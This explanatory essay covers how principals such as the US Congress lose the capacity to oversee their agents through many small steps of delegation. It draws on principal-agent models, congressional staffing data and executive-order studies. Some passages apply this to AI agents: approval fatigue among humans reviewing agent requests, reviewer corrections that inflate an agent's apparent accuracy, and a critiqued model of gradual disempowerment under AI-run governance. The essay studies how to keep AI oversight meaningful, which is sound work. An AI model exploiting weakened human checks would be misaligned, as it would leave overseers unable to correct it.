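# Incremental Delegation and the Loss of Oversight Capacity, from Legislatures to AI Agents

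## Delegation and the capacity to oversee it

To delegate is to hand over a task or power while remaining answerable for the result. Legislatures delegate the writing of detailed rules to government agencies, shareholders delegate the running of a company to its directors, and organizations now delegate a growing share of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Economists and political scientists call whoever hands over the task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, whether that is an official, a firm or an AI system. The principal then oversees the agent, which means finding out how the agent used its authority and correcting it where necessary. A principal can lose the ability to oversee an agent even if it still has the full right to do so.

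An outside member of a thesis jury has the right to fail the candidate, but a juror who first takes an interest when the finished thesis arrives has no time to examine the work properly and usually has to accept it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) give this example in a footnote in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, alongside company directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them and then have little choice but to approve it.

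### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal can have formal authority without real authority because the agent has been doing the work and knows things about it that the principal does not.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one, and the principal can always overrule the recommendation. Either may fail to learn what the projects are worth, though effort improves the odds. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing, she won't choose blindly, because at least one project would be very bad for her, and she does better to accept the agent's recommendation as long as their interests overlap at all. Accepting it gives the agent real authority that no one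 granted. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that make this more likely: the principal has too many activities to follow, decisions cannot wait, or several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene.

They also note a benefit, since an agent who expects to get his way puts more effort into finding good projects. They show that, in one sense, the best-run organizations are always overloaded. A principal must give up some control to have an agent who takes the initiative, so a fall in checking does not prove that something has gone wrong. The worrying case is a principal that could not check properly even if it decided to.

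Such a principal lacks oversight capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information, time and will to check an agent and correct it. Staff need expertise to understand what they are looking at, and it leaves when they do, which is why the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, has urged Congress to get better at keeping experienced staff. Some of the information must come from outside the agent, and there must be time to review it before the decision takes effect. Will can be scarce even where the rest is plentiful, because routine inspection brings a politician little reward, while a scandal makes headlines, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). Each part is a poor substitute for the others. The thesis juror, for example, presumably has the expertise but still lacks oversight capacity.

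### Police patrols and fire alarms

Most of the theory of oversight developed from studies of the US Congress. Woodrow Wilson argued in 1885 that vigilant oversight of administration mattered as much as lawmaking, and later scholars who looked for regular inspection of the agencies often concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that these scholars were looking for only one kind of oversight.

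They called that kind the police patrol. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, quotes their definition: on its own initiative, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find and remedy violations of its goals and discourage others. An example is the yearly hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about their budgets. The other kind is the fire alarm, in which checking starts when somebody affected complains. Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and organized groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

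McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms served Congress better than patrols. Much of the time spent on patrols goes to examining activities that turn out to be in order. With alarms, people who know the matter well and have a stake in it watch the agency, and an agency that expects complaints may behave well even if nobody complains. A legislature that does little visible patrolling is therefore not necessarily neglecting oversight.

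The Congressional Research Service's own example, though, shows a drawback of such alarms, which go off after the damage has started. In 2014, news media and the veterans department's inspector general reported long waiting times at veterans' hospitals. Congress responded with broad investigations and a new law, but by then veterans had died while on the waiting lists.

Scholars still disagree about how much oversight Congress does. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, find that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had counted, though they describe their analysis as exploratory. MacDonald (2023) finds that one committee has devoted a shrinking share of its non-legislative hearings to overseeing the bureaucracy. Both findings can be right, because Selin and Moore also count much oversight that happens outside hearings. Hearings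 do seem to have an effect, since Feinstein reports in *Congress in the Administrative State* that agency infractions that receive a hearing are 18.5% less likely to recur than similar infractions that do not. Some of that difference may come from how committees choose what to hold hearings on.

Relying on alarms also makes infrequent inspection hard to interpret. A principal that seldom inspects anything may have good alarms and few problems, or it may have lost the ability to hear the alarms. Counting inspections can't distinguish the two cases. That requires knowing whether an outsider would notice a problem, whether the complaint would reach the principal, and whether anyone there could judge it.

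### Learning from an alarm

Lupia and McCubbins (1994) took up that last question in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. They argued that delegation becomes abdication exactly when the agent knows so much more than the principal that the principal cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones. They objected both to Max Weber's claim that officials' expertise and secrecy leave a legislature helpless once it has delegated, and to other scholars' assumption that legislatures stay in charge because they have ample means to reward and punish. Rewards and punishments are useless to a legislator who does not know which one is called for.

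A principal can learn what an agent is doing in three ways, and each has a drawback. It can look for itself, which takes time and eats up the savings that were the reason for delegating. It can ask the agent, who knows most and may not want to tell. Or it can listen to an informed third party, who may have an interest in misleading it. (Lupia and McCubbins count the agent's own report as a fire alarm too. The more usual sense, an outsider's complaint, is narrower.)

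Their model covers a single decision. An agency has proposed a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the old one without knowing where the proposal would lead. An informed party says that the new policy is better for the legislature, or that it is worse, and may be lying. A verifier may then reveal the truth. The legislature can also pay to find out directly. Then it decides. Four things help it learn from what it has heard:

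- a penalty for lying
- costly action by somebody who knows the facts
- similar preferences on the part of the informed party and the legislature
- a chance that someone will verify the message

No single condition is necessary or sufficient, except in a few extreme cases. But when all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from alarms. If direct inspection is also too expensive, the legislature has in effect abdicated.

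The deterrent effect of a penalty for lying depends on its size multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the penalty is 100 and one lie in five is exposed, the expected penalty is 20, and nobody will tell a lie worth less than that to them. A legislature that hears "the new policy is better" can therefore rule out that the policy is slightly worse, but not that it is much worse, because then the lie might be worth the risk. Weak penalties deter only small lies, which is a problem for a principal whose main fear is disaster.

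When an action takes considerable effort, the principal can learn something from the agent's decision to take it. An agency that must spend a year on notices, comments and drafts will not do so for a trivial change, so the legislature learns that the change is sizeable, though not whether it is good.

Lupia and McCubbins find all these mechanisms in American law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce their plans and take comments. Environmental statutes widen the right to sue. What is now the Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress. Lobbyists have a reason to be truthful, since one caught misleading a legislator may not get another meeting. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators can manage what they delegate. However, their evidence is mostly the statutes themselves, which show that Congress created ways to be warned of problems,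 but not that these still work or that anyone responds to the warnings.

Later work has made fire-alarm oversight look less dependable. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) review the case of the biased complainant. Just as students protest unexpectedly low grades but never unexpectedly high ones, people complain when an agency refuses them a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. A principal that relies on complaints therefore hears only about wrongful refusals. Cameron and Gordon also describe a model in which a dissenting judge with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening. In elections, they argue, an alarm from a challenger can be very informative, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort.

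Alarms save a principal the work of searching, but the principal still needs some staff and expertise of its own to judge what it hears.

### What small steps add

Lupia and McCubbins observe that legislatures, with few exceptions, do not abdicate formally or on purpose. If a legislature becomes unable to judge its agents, the cause is something other than intent. Their model cannot explain that cause, because it covers a single decision and treats the effort needed to check directly as fixed in advance. Over a long relationship that effort changes, partly because of earlier delegation.

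Incremental delegation means handing over authority in many small steps, without anyone deciding to transfer control. For example, an office might have ten reviewers with a combined 400 hours a week to review 100 files, or four hours per file. If the number of files grows by 10% a year and the staff stays the same, each file gets about two hours after seven years and about one after fifteen. Each year's manager compares the load with last year's and correctly finds it a little heavier. Nobody ever proposes going from four hours to one in a single step, which would at least have been debated.

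The steps can weaken oversight even when they do not concern it. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, says changes inside Congress that weakened oversight were largely by-products of reorganizations meant to concentrate lawmaking in the hands of party leaders, and that none was intended to weaken oversight.

Something similar can happen with software permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people. It recommends that organizations write their permission rules as code, partly so that they can check the combined effect of many individual grants against their safety limits. A person approving one more permission may not see the others.

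### Seven mechanisms

Seven mechanisms could turn a run of reasonable steps into a loss of oversight capacity:

1. Checking falls as trust grows, because after a run of good results the principal looks less often and less closely.
2. The principal cuts the staff and budgets that pay for checking, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent.
3. Skill goes through disuse and turnover: people who no longer do a kind of work become worse at judging it (deskilling), and those who could judge it leave.
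4. Volume outruns review, and reviewers slide into approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many routine approvals.
5. The principal comes to depend on the agent's own information, until it has no other account to compare with the agent's.
6. Recall, the taking back of delegated authority, is harder than the grant was.
7. The principal gains by not looking, since whatever it found would bring blame, cost or delay.

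The claim that principals gain by not monitoring their agents is the most contested of these. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, describes the "abdication hypothesis" that members of Congress care more about re-election than policy, so they pass a law with a popular and vague goal, take the credit, and leave an unelected agency to impose the costs. Postell objects that members constantly try to influence agencies and that agencies often respond. Political scientists have also argued that Congress controls agencies in advance by writing procedures that decide who gets a say. Postell's objection is a good one against the idea that legislators are indifferent, but it is weaker against the narrower idea that a legislator may want a say in particular decisions without responsibility for the programme as a whole.

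The difficulty of recall depends a good deal on what happens when the principal does nothing. If an agency's rule stands until the legislature passes a law against it, every obstacle to passing laws protects the agency. Lupia and McCubbins mention the opposite arrangement, in which a proposal fails unless the legislature explicitly approves it.

When the volume of decisions strains oversight, sending more of them to a human for approval may make matters worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive verification requests too often may start approving them by rule of thumb, without engaging with the content, and so keep only nominal authority. They propose interrupting people only for uncertain or high-stakes steps. Their design argument draws on alarm-fatigue research, and they did not test it on people supervising AI agents. They consider it an open question how many such agents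 one expert can reliably oversee.

The mechanisms that erode oversight capacity leave different evidence. Staff cuts appear in payrolls and budgets. Lost skill is much harder to see because the work stays correct as long as the agent does it well, and the loss may go unnoticed until people are tested without the agent. When a principal prefers not to know, the people, money and documents are all in place, but nobody uses them.

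## Why a principal checks less over time

Economic models of delegation help to distinguish a sensible cut in checking from a loss of oversight capacity. If the principal cut back only because it trusted the agent, checking should return to its old level once the agent becomes unreliable and loses that trust. If checking stays low, there must be another reason, possibly that the principal has lost the capacity to check.

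### A sensible reduction

A simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much trust alone can reduce checking. The agent always knows what the possible projects are worth, whereas in the full model he has to work to find out. The principal learns this by checking, which succeeds with probability E. If she learns it, she chooses her favourite project and gains B. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely their interests coincide. In the simplest case, only her favourite project is worth anything to her, and α is the probability that it is also the agent's favourite. Checking costs her cE²/2, so each further increase in E costs more than the last.

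Her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)αB − cE²/2

Checking slightly more brings her B(1 − α) per unit of E, the difference between her favourite project and an average proposal, and costs her cE. She does best where the two are equal:

E* = B(1 − α)/c

With B = 1 and c = 0.4, the principal checks half the time (E* = 0.5) when α is 0.8, and one time in eight (E* = 0.125) when α rises to 0.95. Her trust has grown by less than a fifth, but her checking has fallen by three quarters because it depends on the chance that a proposal is wrong for her, which has dropped from 0.2 to 0.05.

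Checking less leaves the principal better off. If she kept checking half the time at the higher level of trust, her payoff would be 0.925, less than the 0.95 from accepting everything unread. Fewer bad proposals also get through, about 4 in 100 instead of 10.

Other changes, such as a heavier workload, reduce checking in the same way. When several owners share the profit equally, each gets only a fraction of the benefit of checking and hopes somebody else will do it. Good performance measures also give a principal less reason to inspect the work itself. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office largely relied on budgets and bonuses to control the mature businesses but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure.

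The full model also has a feedback loop, in which an agent who expects to get his way works harder, giving the principal even less reason to check. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the two responses settle at a single stable level, so the same conditions always produce the same amount of checking. If α fell back to 0.8, she would go back to checking half the time.

Information is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. Stephenson, in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, applies this principle to agencies, using the example of an environmental regulator deciding whether to ban asbestos. The regulator has most reason to do research when it would otherwise be indifferent between banning asbestos and not banning it. If a ban becomes procedurally harder to issue, a regulator that would have banned asbestos on what it already knew does more research, because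 the added burden brings it closer to indifference, while one that was already inclined not to ban it does less. By the same reasoning, making approval more burdensome might lead a trusting principal to check more, though Stephenson does not consider that case.

### When checking does not recover

Aghion and Tirole keep the cost of checking, c, fixed. The following illustration, which is not part of their model and uses invented numbers, treats checking as a skill that needs practice. While the principal checks only one proposal in eight, her reviewers leave or lose touch with the work, and c rises from 0.4 to 1.6. If the agent then becomes less reliable and α falls back to 0.8, the formula gives 0.2/1.6, so she still checks only one proposal in eight.

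| | α | c | Checking (E*) | Bad proposals accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Trust has grown | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 4.4 |
| Trust has gone and so has the skill | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.125 | 17.5 |

The rate of checking is the same in the last two rows, but four times as many bad proposals get through in the last.

She could rebuild her ability to check by checking half the time anyway, in the hope that practice makes checking easier again. Her payoff would be 0.70 in a year of rebuilding, compared with 0.81 if she carried on as she was, and would rise to 0.85 a year afterwards. Even if one year of rebuilding is enough, the later gains take about three years to make up for the loss, so a principal who expects to leave in two years has no reason to start.

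In this model, checking declines lastingly only if it gets harder with disuse and the principal cannot or will not do the work to make it easier again. Otherwise, growing trust, a heavier workload or extra co-owners reduce checking only while they last. Whether people do lose the ability to check is an empirical question, which researchers have studied among doctors, programmers and pilots.

In a remark about growing firms, Aghion and Tirole suppose that a principal gets better at monitoring her subordinates with experience, which is close to the first assumption. They argue from this that a firm that grows slowly may stifle initiative, because its head comes to know everyone's work too well. They don't consider what happens if the experience is lost.

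They do show that the agent can influence how much effort the principal's investigation takes. He may have background knowledge that would make it easier, such as which projects are worth considering. But if he shares it, she is more likely to find the project she prefers and overrule him. An agent who always knows the payoffs gets the project he wants whenever she is uninformed, so he has nothing to gain by helping her.

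### Misjudging the agent

These examples assume that the principal knows α, but a real principal has to estimate it, and fewer checks give her less evidence. If she checks one proposal in eight, a fall in α from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the number of bad proposals she discovers from about 0.6 to 2.5 per 100, an increase she could easily attribute to chance.

The principal may also overestimate the agent's accuracy. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) uses the term "masking" for what happens when a reviewer corrects an agent's work and the organization then judges the agent by the corrected version. Suppose the agent is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The delivered work is then right 90% of the time (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70), so the agent's accuracy appears 35% higher than it is. In Azevedo's simulations, a rule that bases the agent's authority on corrected results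 grants it 36% too much authority.

The size of the gap depends partly on the convention for how old evidence fades. The agent in the example has a true success rate of 80% but scores 66.7% because Azevedo lets old evidence fade towards zero. If it faded towards 50% instead, the score would be 75% and the gap about 23%.

The effect on checking could be large. Using the two scores as values of α in Aghion and Tirole's formula, with the same B and c as before, gives a checking rate of 0.83 for the uncorrected score and 0.25 for the corrected one. Neither paper makes this calculation. The mistake tends to become noticeable, however, because delivered accuracy falls to about 73% once the reviewer sees only a quarter of the work. The principal can reverse a cut caused by masking alone, but the damage lasts if the reviewers have left by the time the errors appear.

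A principal may not be able to cut review much. Azevedo calculates that if an agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the output they check, the reviewer must check 85% of the output to reach 80% accuracy.

His remedy is to record results separately before and after correction. He concedes that the "before" figure is hard to get, since it requires setting aside some work ahead of review or running a separate test. The evidence for the theory as a whole is thin, consisting of simulations built on the theory's own assumptions and one reconstructed software workflow, in which a stage with 62% accuracy appeared to have 90%. The simulations assume that the reviewer's catch rate never changes and that the agents do not adapt to the reviewer. The basic arithmetic of masking doesn't depend on this evidence or these assumptions, but how often organizations make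 the mistake is unknown.

### Does capacity shrink by 8% a year?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how human institutions lose the capacity to contest and change AI recommendations when governments hand the allocation of public resources to highly capable AI systems. In the model, this capacity shrinks each year by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions delegated, and by another 9% if nobody uses it. If governments delegate every decision and nobody uses the capacity, half of it is lost in under four years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other rates.

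Sahoo considers the result robust because every scenario reaches this point. But the equation contains only losses, so capacity can never rise, whatever positive rates one puts in. Adding a term for hiring or training could change the outcome. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under the most ambitious package of reforms, which the equation as printed does not allow.

The 8% figure is also poorly supported. Sahoo cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011) for the finding that organizations lose 5–15% of their operational knowledge per task cycle when they outsource work, but the abstract of that article describes a theoretical framework and a review of research themes, not a measurement. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, credits that article with showing the benefits of describing experience in finer detail, and names other studies as those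 that examined whether knowledge decays. She also says researchers are trying to explain why forgetting varies, which is a reason to doubt any single annual rate.

For reliance on AI, Sahoo cites *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, as showing that people's ability to correct an AI system declines by 10–15% a month. *Beyond Accuracy* instead studied how well people learn to recognize when an AI system errs, and how this affects the joint performance of the person and the system. Sahoo also derives an annual rate of 10–15%, but a loss of 10% a month would compound to 72% a year.

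Other references match the claims they are cited for no better. An article that Sahoo cites on staff succession is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Another, cited for the decay of unused skills, has a title beginning "No temporal decay". The only source with a figure of almost exactly 8% is a 1989 book. Sahoo cites it on the privatization of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

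Sahoo also tests the model against US budget data, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the federal government spent trillions of dollars that year. Spending is also, at best, a rough measure of what an institution can do.

The 8% is best read as an assumption, and the model shows what would follow if capacity only ever declined. One of the warning signs Sahoo proposes, that people challenge AI recommendations less often, is also ambiguous, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a principal also challenges an agent less often when the agent is more reliable.

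### Delegation that nobody can undo

Authority can also stay with an agent when the principal can still check the agent's work. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models a legislature that needs a supermajority to change the law, while events keep altering the law's effects. For example, the effects of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, change as the population ages and new drugs appear, even if the statute stays the same.

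In their example, policy outcomes are points on a line. One pivotal legislator wants an outcome of 0, another wants 2, and the existing law produces 1.5. Both must agree to any change. In the next period, events will push the outcome up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, and each legislator's loss is the square of the distance from her ideal. Under the existing law, the legislator who wants 2 loses 0.25 now and either 0 or 1 in the next period, for an expected total of 0.75. With an agency that always steered the outcome to 1.4, she would lose 0.36 in each period, for a total of 0.72. She prefers the agency because it removes the uncertainty, even though 1.4 is further from her ideal than 1.5. The legislator who wants 0 prefers it too. They can agree on any agency whose target lies between about 1.39 and 1.54.

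The two legislators cannot correct for a shock themselves, because whichever one benefits from it will block any change. The same veto later protects the agency, and both legislators know this when they delegate. Callander and Krehbiel argue that the legislators delegate authority precisely because they will not be able to take it back.

In this model, everyone knows at least as much as the agency, and nobody's skills decline. Being hard to revoke is enough to make a grant of authority permanent, so permanence doesn't prove that a legislature has lost its capacity to oversee. Delegation is also sensible in the model, at least while the agency's aims stay the same, as Callander and Krehbiel assume. If those aims changed, the veto would protect the agency just as well.

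Principals may also delegate because they could be replaced. Sasso (2017), in *Three Essays on Delegation*, considers a legislator who may lose office to a rival. The rival would normally replace the old policy with her own favourite. But an agent can build quality into a policy, such as an efficient system for collecting a tax, and that quality is lost if anybody moves the policy. Suppose the agent's ideal policy is at 0, the incumbent's at 1 and the rival's at 2. The rival will keep a policy at 2/3 if its quality is worth at least 1.78 to her, the square of her distance from it. The incumbent gets the same quality from a policy only 1/3 away from her ideal. Delegation therefore insures her against losing the election, and Sasso finds that it becomes more attractive as the two sides move further apart. The rival still has the formal authority to replace the policy, but she would lose its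 quality by doing so.

Sasso then lets the incumbent invest in making the agent better at producing quality. She never does so if her re-election is certain, because the agent would adjust the policy until she gained nothing from it. If she has a real chance of losing, she may invest, and if she does, she invests enough to get a policy that both sides will keep. The investment does not improve the legislature's capacity to oversee the agent, which the model omits because Sasso assumes that everyone can see what the agent does. Where legislators cannot see that, the same investment could leave them with a more capable agent and no better way to judge its work.

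## The US Congress and its staff

In 1914 the committees of the House and Senate together employed just over 300 people. The executive branch grew from about 50,000 employees in the 1870s to more than 500,000 in the 1920s. When Congress needed an expert, it usually borrowed one from the agencies it oversaw. *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) describes how Congress slowly acquired its own staff and information.

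In 1921 Congress created the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It took over the auditing of agencies from the Treasury, a department under the president. The Federal Register Act of 1935 required the government to publish executive orders and agency rules. Until then, presidents had issued thousands of directives that Congress did not immediately know about.

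The biggest change came with the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. Before the act, only two committees had expert staff who tended to stay. The act allowed every committee up to four professionals, and committee staff nearly doubled by 1950. The reason, according to the congressional report on the bill, was that Congress often delegated rule-making "without making any provision for follow-up".

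A second reorganization act, in 1970, raised the number of professionals to six per committee and turned the Library of Congress's reference service into the Congressional Research Service, with more analysts and broader duties. In 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, Congress passed a law restricting this practice, known as impoundment. The law also set up the Congressional Budget Office, which gave members forecasts and cost estimates that did not come from the president's budget office.

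### The cuts of 1995

In 1994 Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years. Their platform, the Contract with America, had promised to cut committee staff by a third, and in the House they did so within months.

| Staff | 1977 | 1994 | 1995 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,891 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,170 (2023) |
| Senate committees | 1,084 | 1,094 | 915 | 1,194 (2022) |
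| House members' offices | 6,556 | 7,284 | 6,502 | 6,680 (2023) |
| House officers and officials | 271 | 521 | 818 | 1,190 (2023) |

The House figures come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), and the Senate figures from *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). Both sets of figures are counts of names in congressional telephone directories, because neither chamber seems to keep an official total.

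Some of the fall in House committee staff may reflect staff being counted elsewhere. The staff of House officers, such as the Clerk and the Chief Administrative Officer, grew by 297 in the same year, and Petersen notes that these officers took over some administrative work from a committee. But even if all 297 had moved from committees, the committees would still have lost 392 people, a fifth of their staff. House committees had also already lost 283 people between 1992 and 1993, when Democrats controlled the House.

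Senate committees were back above their 1994 level by 2004. House committees never recovered.

The agencies that serve Congress shrank too. In *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015 and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27%. The research service had 609 employees in 2015, which implies about 835 in 1994. GAO later regained some staff, reaching the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal 2025, but is now shrinking again.

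Federal spending grew from about $1.5 trillion in 1994 to about $6.1 trillion in 2023, roughly doubling after inflation, so House committees were overseeing twice the spending with 40% fewer people. Spending is a crude measure of their work, because much of the growth went to pensions and health care, and a bigger pension bill does not need proportionately more overseers. The measure still has some value, though. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health programmes, made over $95 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's Senate testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026).

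This is strong evidence that Congress cut the staff who do its checking, but growing trust in the executive does not explain the cut. The Republicans who made it faced a Democratic president, Bill Clinton, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a principal who trusts her agent less checks more. They had promised the cut in their campaign and made it within one year. Afterward, the government gradually grew, and the House did not replace the staff it had let go.

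### The Office of Technology Assessment

The new majority also closed an entire agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress had created in 1972 to tell it what new technologies could do and what consequences they might have. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and approved its major studies. For each study, OTA staff convened a panel of outside experts with differing views and interests, and the report usually set out options without recommending one. OTA produced roughly 750 reports and papers. At the end it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch.

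OTA's staff also helped members while they were writing bills. According to the Brennan Center, during the long debates over the Clean Air Act, OTA wrote a report on air pollution and provided modelling expertise so that the House and Senate committees could see what different provisions would do.

OTA was politically vulnerable in 1995. Republicans had promised a smaller Congress, and closing an agency was a visible way to keep that promise. Critics said that its studies took too long to be useful and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives had distrusted it since the 1980s, when its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. OTA also had Republican defenders, including Senator Chuck Grassley, a former board member, who thought it was one of the few neutral sources Congress had. The House at one point voted to keep some money for the agency, but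 the final bill did not include it.

GAO has since taken over part of the job. The staff of its science and technology team grew from 49 in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, slightly more than OTA had when it closed. Brown lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still in progress, on subjects from fusion energy to brain-computer interfaces. That is about six a year, compared with about 30 at OTA, but OTA's total includes short papers, so the comparison overstates the difference. GAO's team also publishes two-page summaries and has other duties, such as helping Congress oversee federal science programmes.

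GAO's team has roughly matched OTA's staff numbers and replaced a good part of its reporting, but much less of its working relationships and day-to-day advice. The Brennan Center cites a National Academy of Public Administration review that found gaps in networking, consultation and medium-length studies. Congress still has no standing arrangement for keeping a group of outside experts involved throughout a policy debate, as OTA's panels could be. The Brennan Center wants GAO's team to run one.

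### Why the capacity did not come back

House committees still had few staff in 2023, which a promise made in 1994 cannot explain. Brookings' 2019 essay *Improving congressional capacity to address problems and oversee the executive branch* attributes much of the problem to competition between the parties. From the 1950s to about 1980, Democrats could expect to keep the House. Since then, both parties have had a chance of winning a majority in most elections, so the minority has less reason to help the majority look capable, and members of the president's party have less reason to embarrass him. The essay cites a study of congressional investigations from 1898 to 2014 that found more scrutiny of the executive when the party opposing the president controlled Congress.

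This is a partisan version of the seventh mechanism, in which the principal gains by not looking. It explains Congress's lack of will to investigate better than its lack of staff, since a party that expects to face a hostile president every few years should want investigators ready.

Another explanation is that party leaders took over work that committees used to do. The number of staff in House leadership offices roughly tripled between 1977 and 2023, while the number in committees fell by 38%. But leadership offices gained well under 200 people and committees lost more than 700, so leadership offices did not simply absorb the committees' staff. More plausibly, committee expertise is in less demand once leaders negotiate the important bills themselves, often as one enormous spending package. That would fit the Niskanen Center's view that weaker oversight was a by-product of centralization.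 The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the two trends coincided.

House rules cap staff salaries, and Brookings argues that the cap mainly hurts committees, which need specialists who can earn more elsewhere. It also cites research on House members' personal offices, which found that members with highly experienced staff tended to be more effective lawmakers, while the number of legislative staff made no measurable difference. If the same is true of committees, the staff counts above understate the loss when a beginner replaces an expert. But that research measured success in passing laws, which takes different skills from finding out what an agency has done.

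Surveys of staff are also good evidence that Congress is short of experienced people. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81% of senior congressional staff said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. A year later, a group of political scientists ran the Congressional Capacity Survey, which asked staff about their careers, knowledge and sources of information. The respondents were mostly young, with only a few years' experience in Congress, and many expected to leave soon. These surveys are weaker evidence of decline, because nobody had asked staff the same questions before 1995.

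Congress has also let a routine occasion for oversight lapse. Many programmes are authorized by laws that expire after some years, so that a committee has to review the programme before renewing it. Congress often keeps funding these programmes without renewing the laws. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, it provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorizations had expired. Thinly staffed committees may be one reason, but gridlock would produce the same result. The lapses probably result from lost capacity as much as they contribute to it.

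When Congress lacks its own experts, it relies more on people with something to sell. The Brennan Center's example is a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras on the US border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. The technology did not work properly and showed signs of trouble by 2007. That year Boeing, which was building the fence, assured Congress that it was using proven technology, and Congress apparently took its word. Congress did have another source, because GAO told House members in October 2007 that the project was running late. So although the case resembles the fifth mechanism, dependence on the agent's own information, Congress seems instead to have lacked people who could follow up on GAO's warning, or the will to do so.

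### Executive orders before and after 1945

None of this proves that congressional staff affect what a president does. Bolton and Thrower looked for this effect in executive orders, the directives with which presidents tell agencies how to carry out the law. In their theory, a Congress with few staff cannot write detailed statutes, so it leaves even a president it opposes plenty of discretion, and that president will use executive orders to get round it. A well-staffed Congress can write tighter laws and watch how agencies apply them. It will do this mainly to presidents it disagrees with, who should then issue fewer orders.

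One study counted the non-ceremonial executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013 and split the series at 1945, just before the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. It compared years of divided government, when the opposing party held at least one chamber, with years of unified government under the same president, controlling for war, inflation, federal spending and the stage of the presidency. Divided government was associated with 55% more orders a year before 1945 and 10% fewer from 1945 on.

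The earlier result rests on only six years of divided government, so Bolton and Thrower repeated the analysis with two measures that vary more: the ideological distance between the president and Congress, and the share of seats held by the president's party. They found the same pattern. The later result is less robust. If the second period starts in 1946 or 1947 instead, the effect is still negative but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

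Many things changed in the 1940s besides staffing, so they also replaced the dividing line with the number of committee staff. In that version the effect of divided government on the logarithm of the number of orders is about

1.68 − 0.24 × ln(committee staff)

With 300 committee staff, as in 1914, presidents are estimated to issue 36% more orders under divided government. The effect disappears at about 1,100 staff. With 3,000, roughly the 1994 level, they issue 21% fewer orders, and with 2,200, roughly the level after the 1995 cuts, they issue 15% fewer. By this estimate, the cuts weakened the restraint on presidents without removing it. A check using only 1995 to 2013 supports this, as the effect was still negative in that period.

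These numbers are less precise than they look because Bolton and Thrower had actual staff counts for only three years before 1947 (1914, 1930 and 1935) and filled in the rest by drawing straight lines between known points. The equation's estimates for a poorly staffed Congress therefore rest mostly on a few observations from an era that differed from ours in many other ways. Bolton and Thrower suggest testing the theory on governors' orders, since state legislatures vary far more in capacity.

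### Orders by another name

A president can issue fewer executive orders without doing less, because memoranda can have the same legal effect. The law requires the government to publish executive orders and proclamations, but not memoranda. In *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, Kaufman and Rogowski collected 33,921 presidential directives of all kinds from 1946 to 2020. They used a statistical model, trained on earlier ratings of executive orders, to identify the roughly 6,000 that mattered most.

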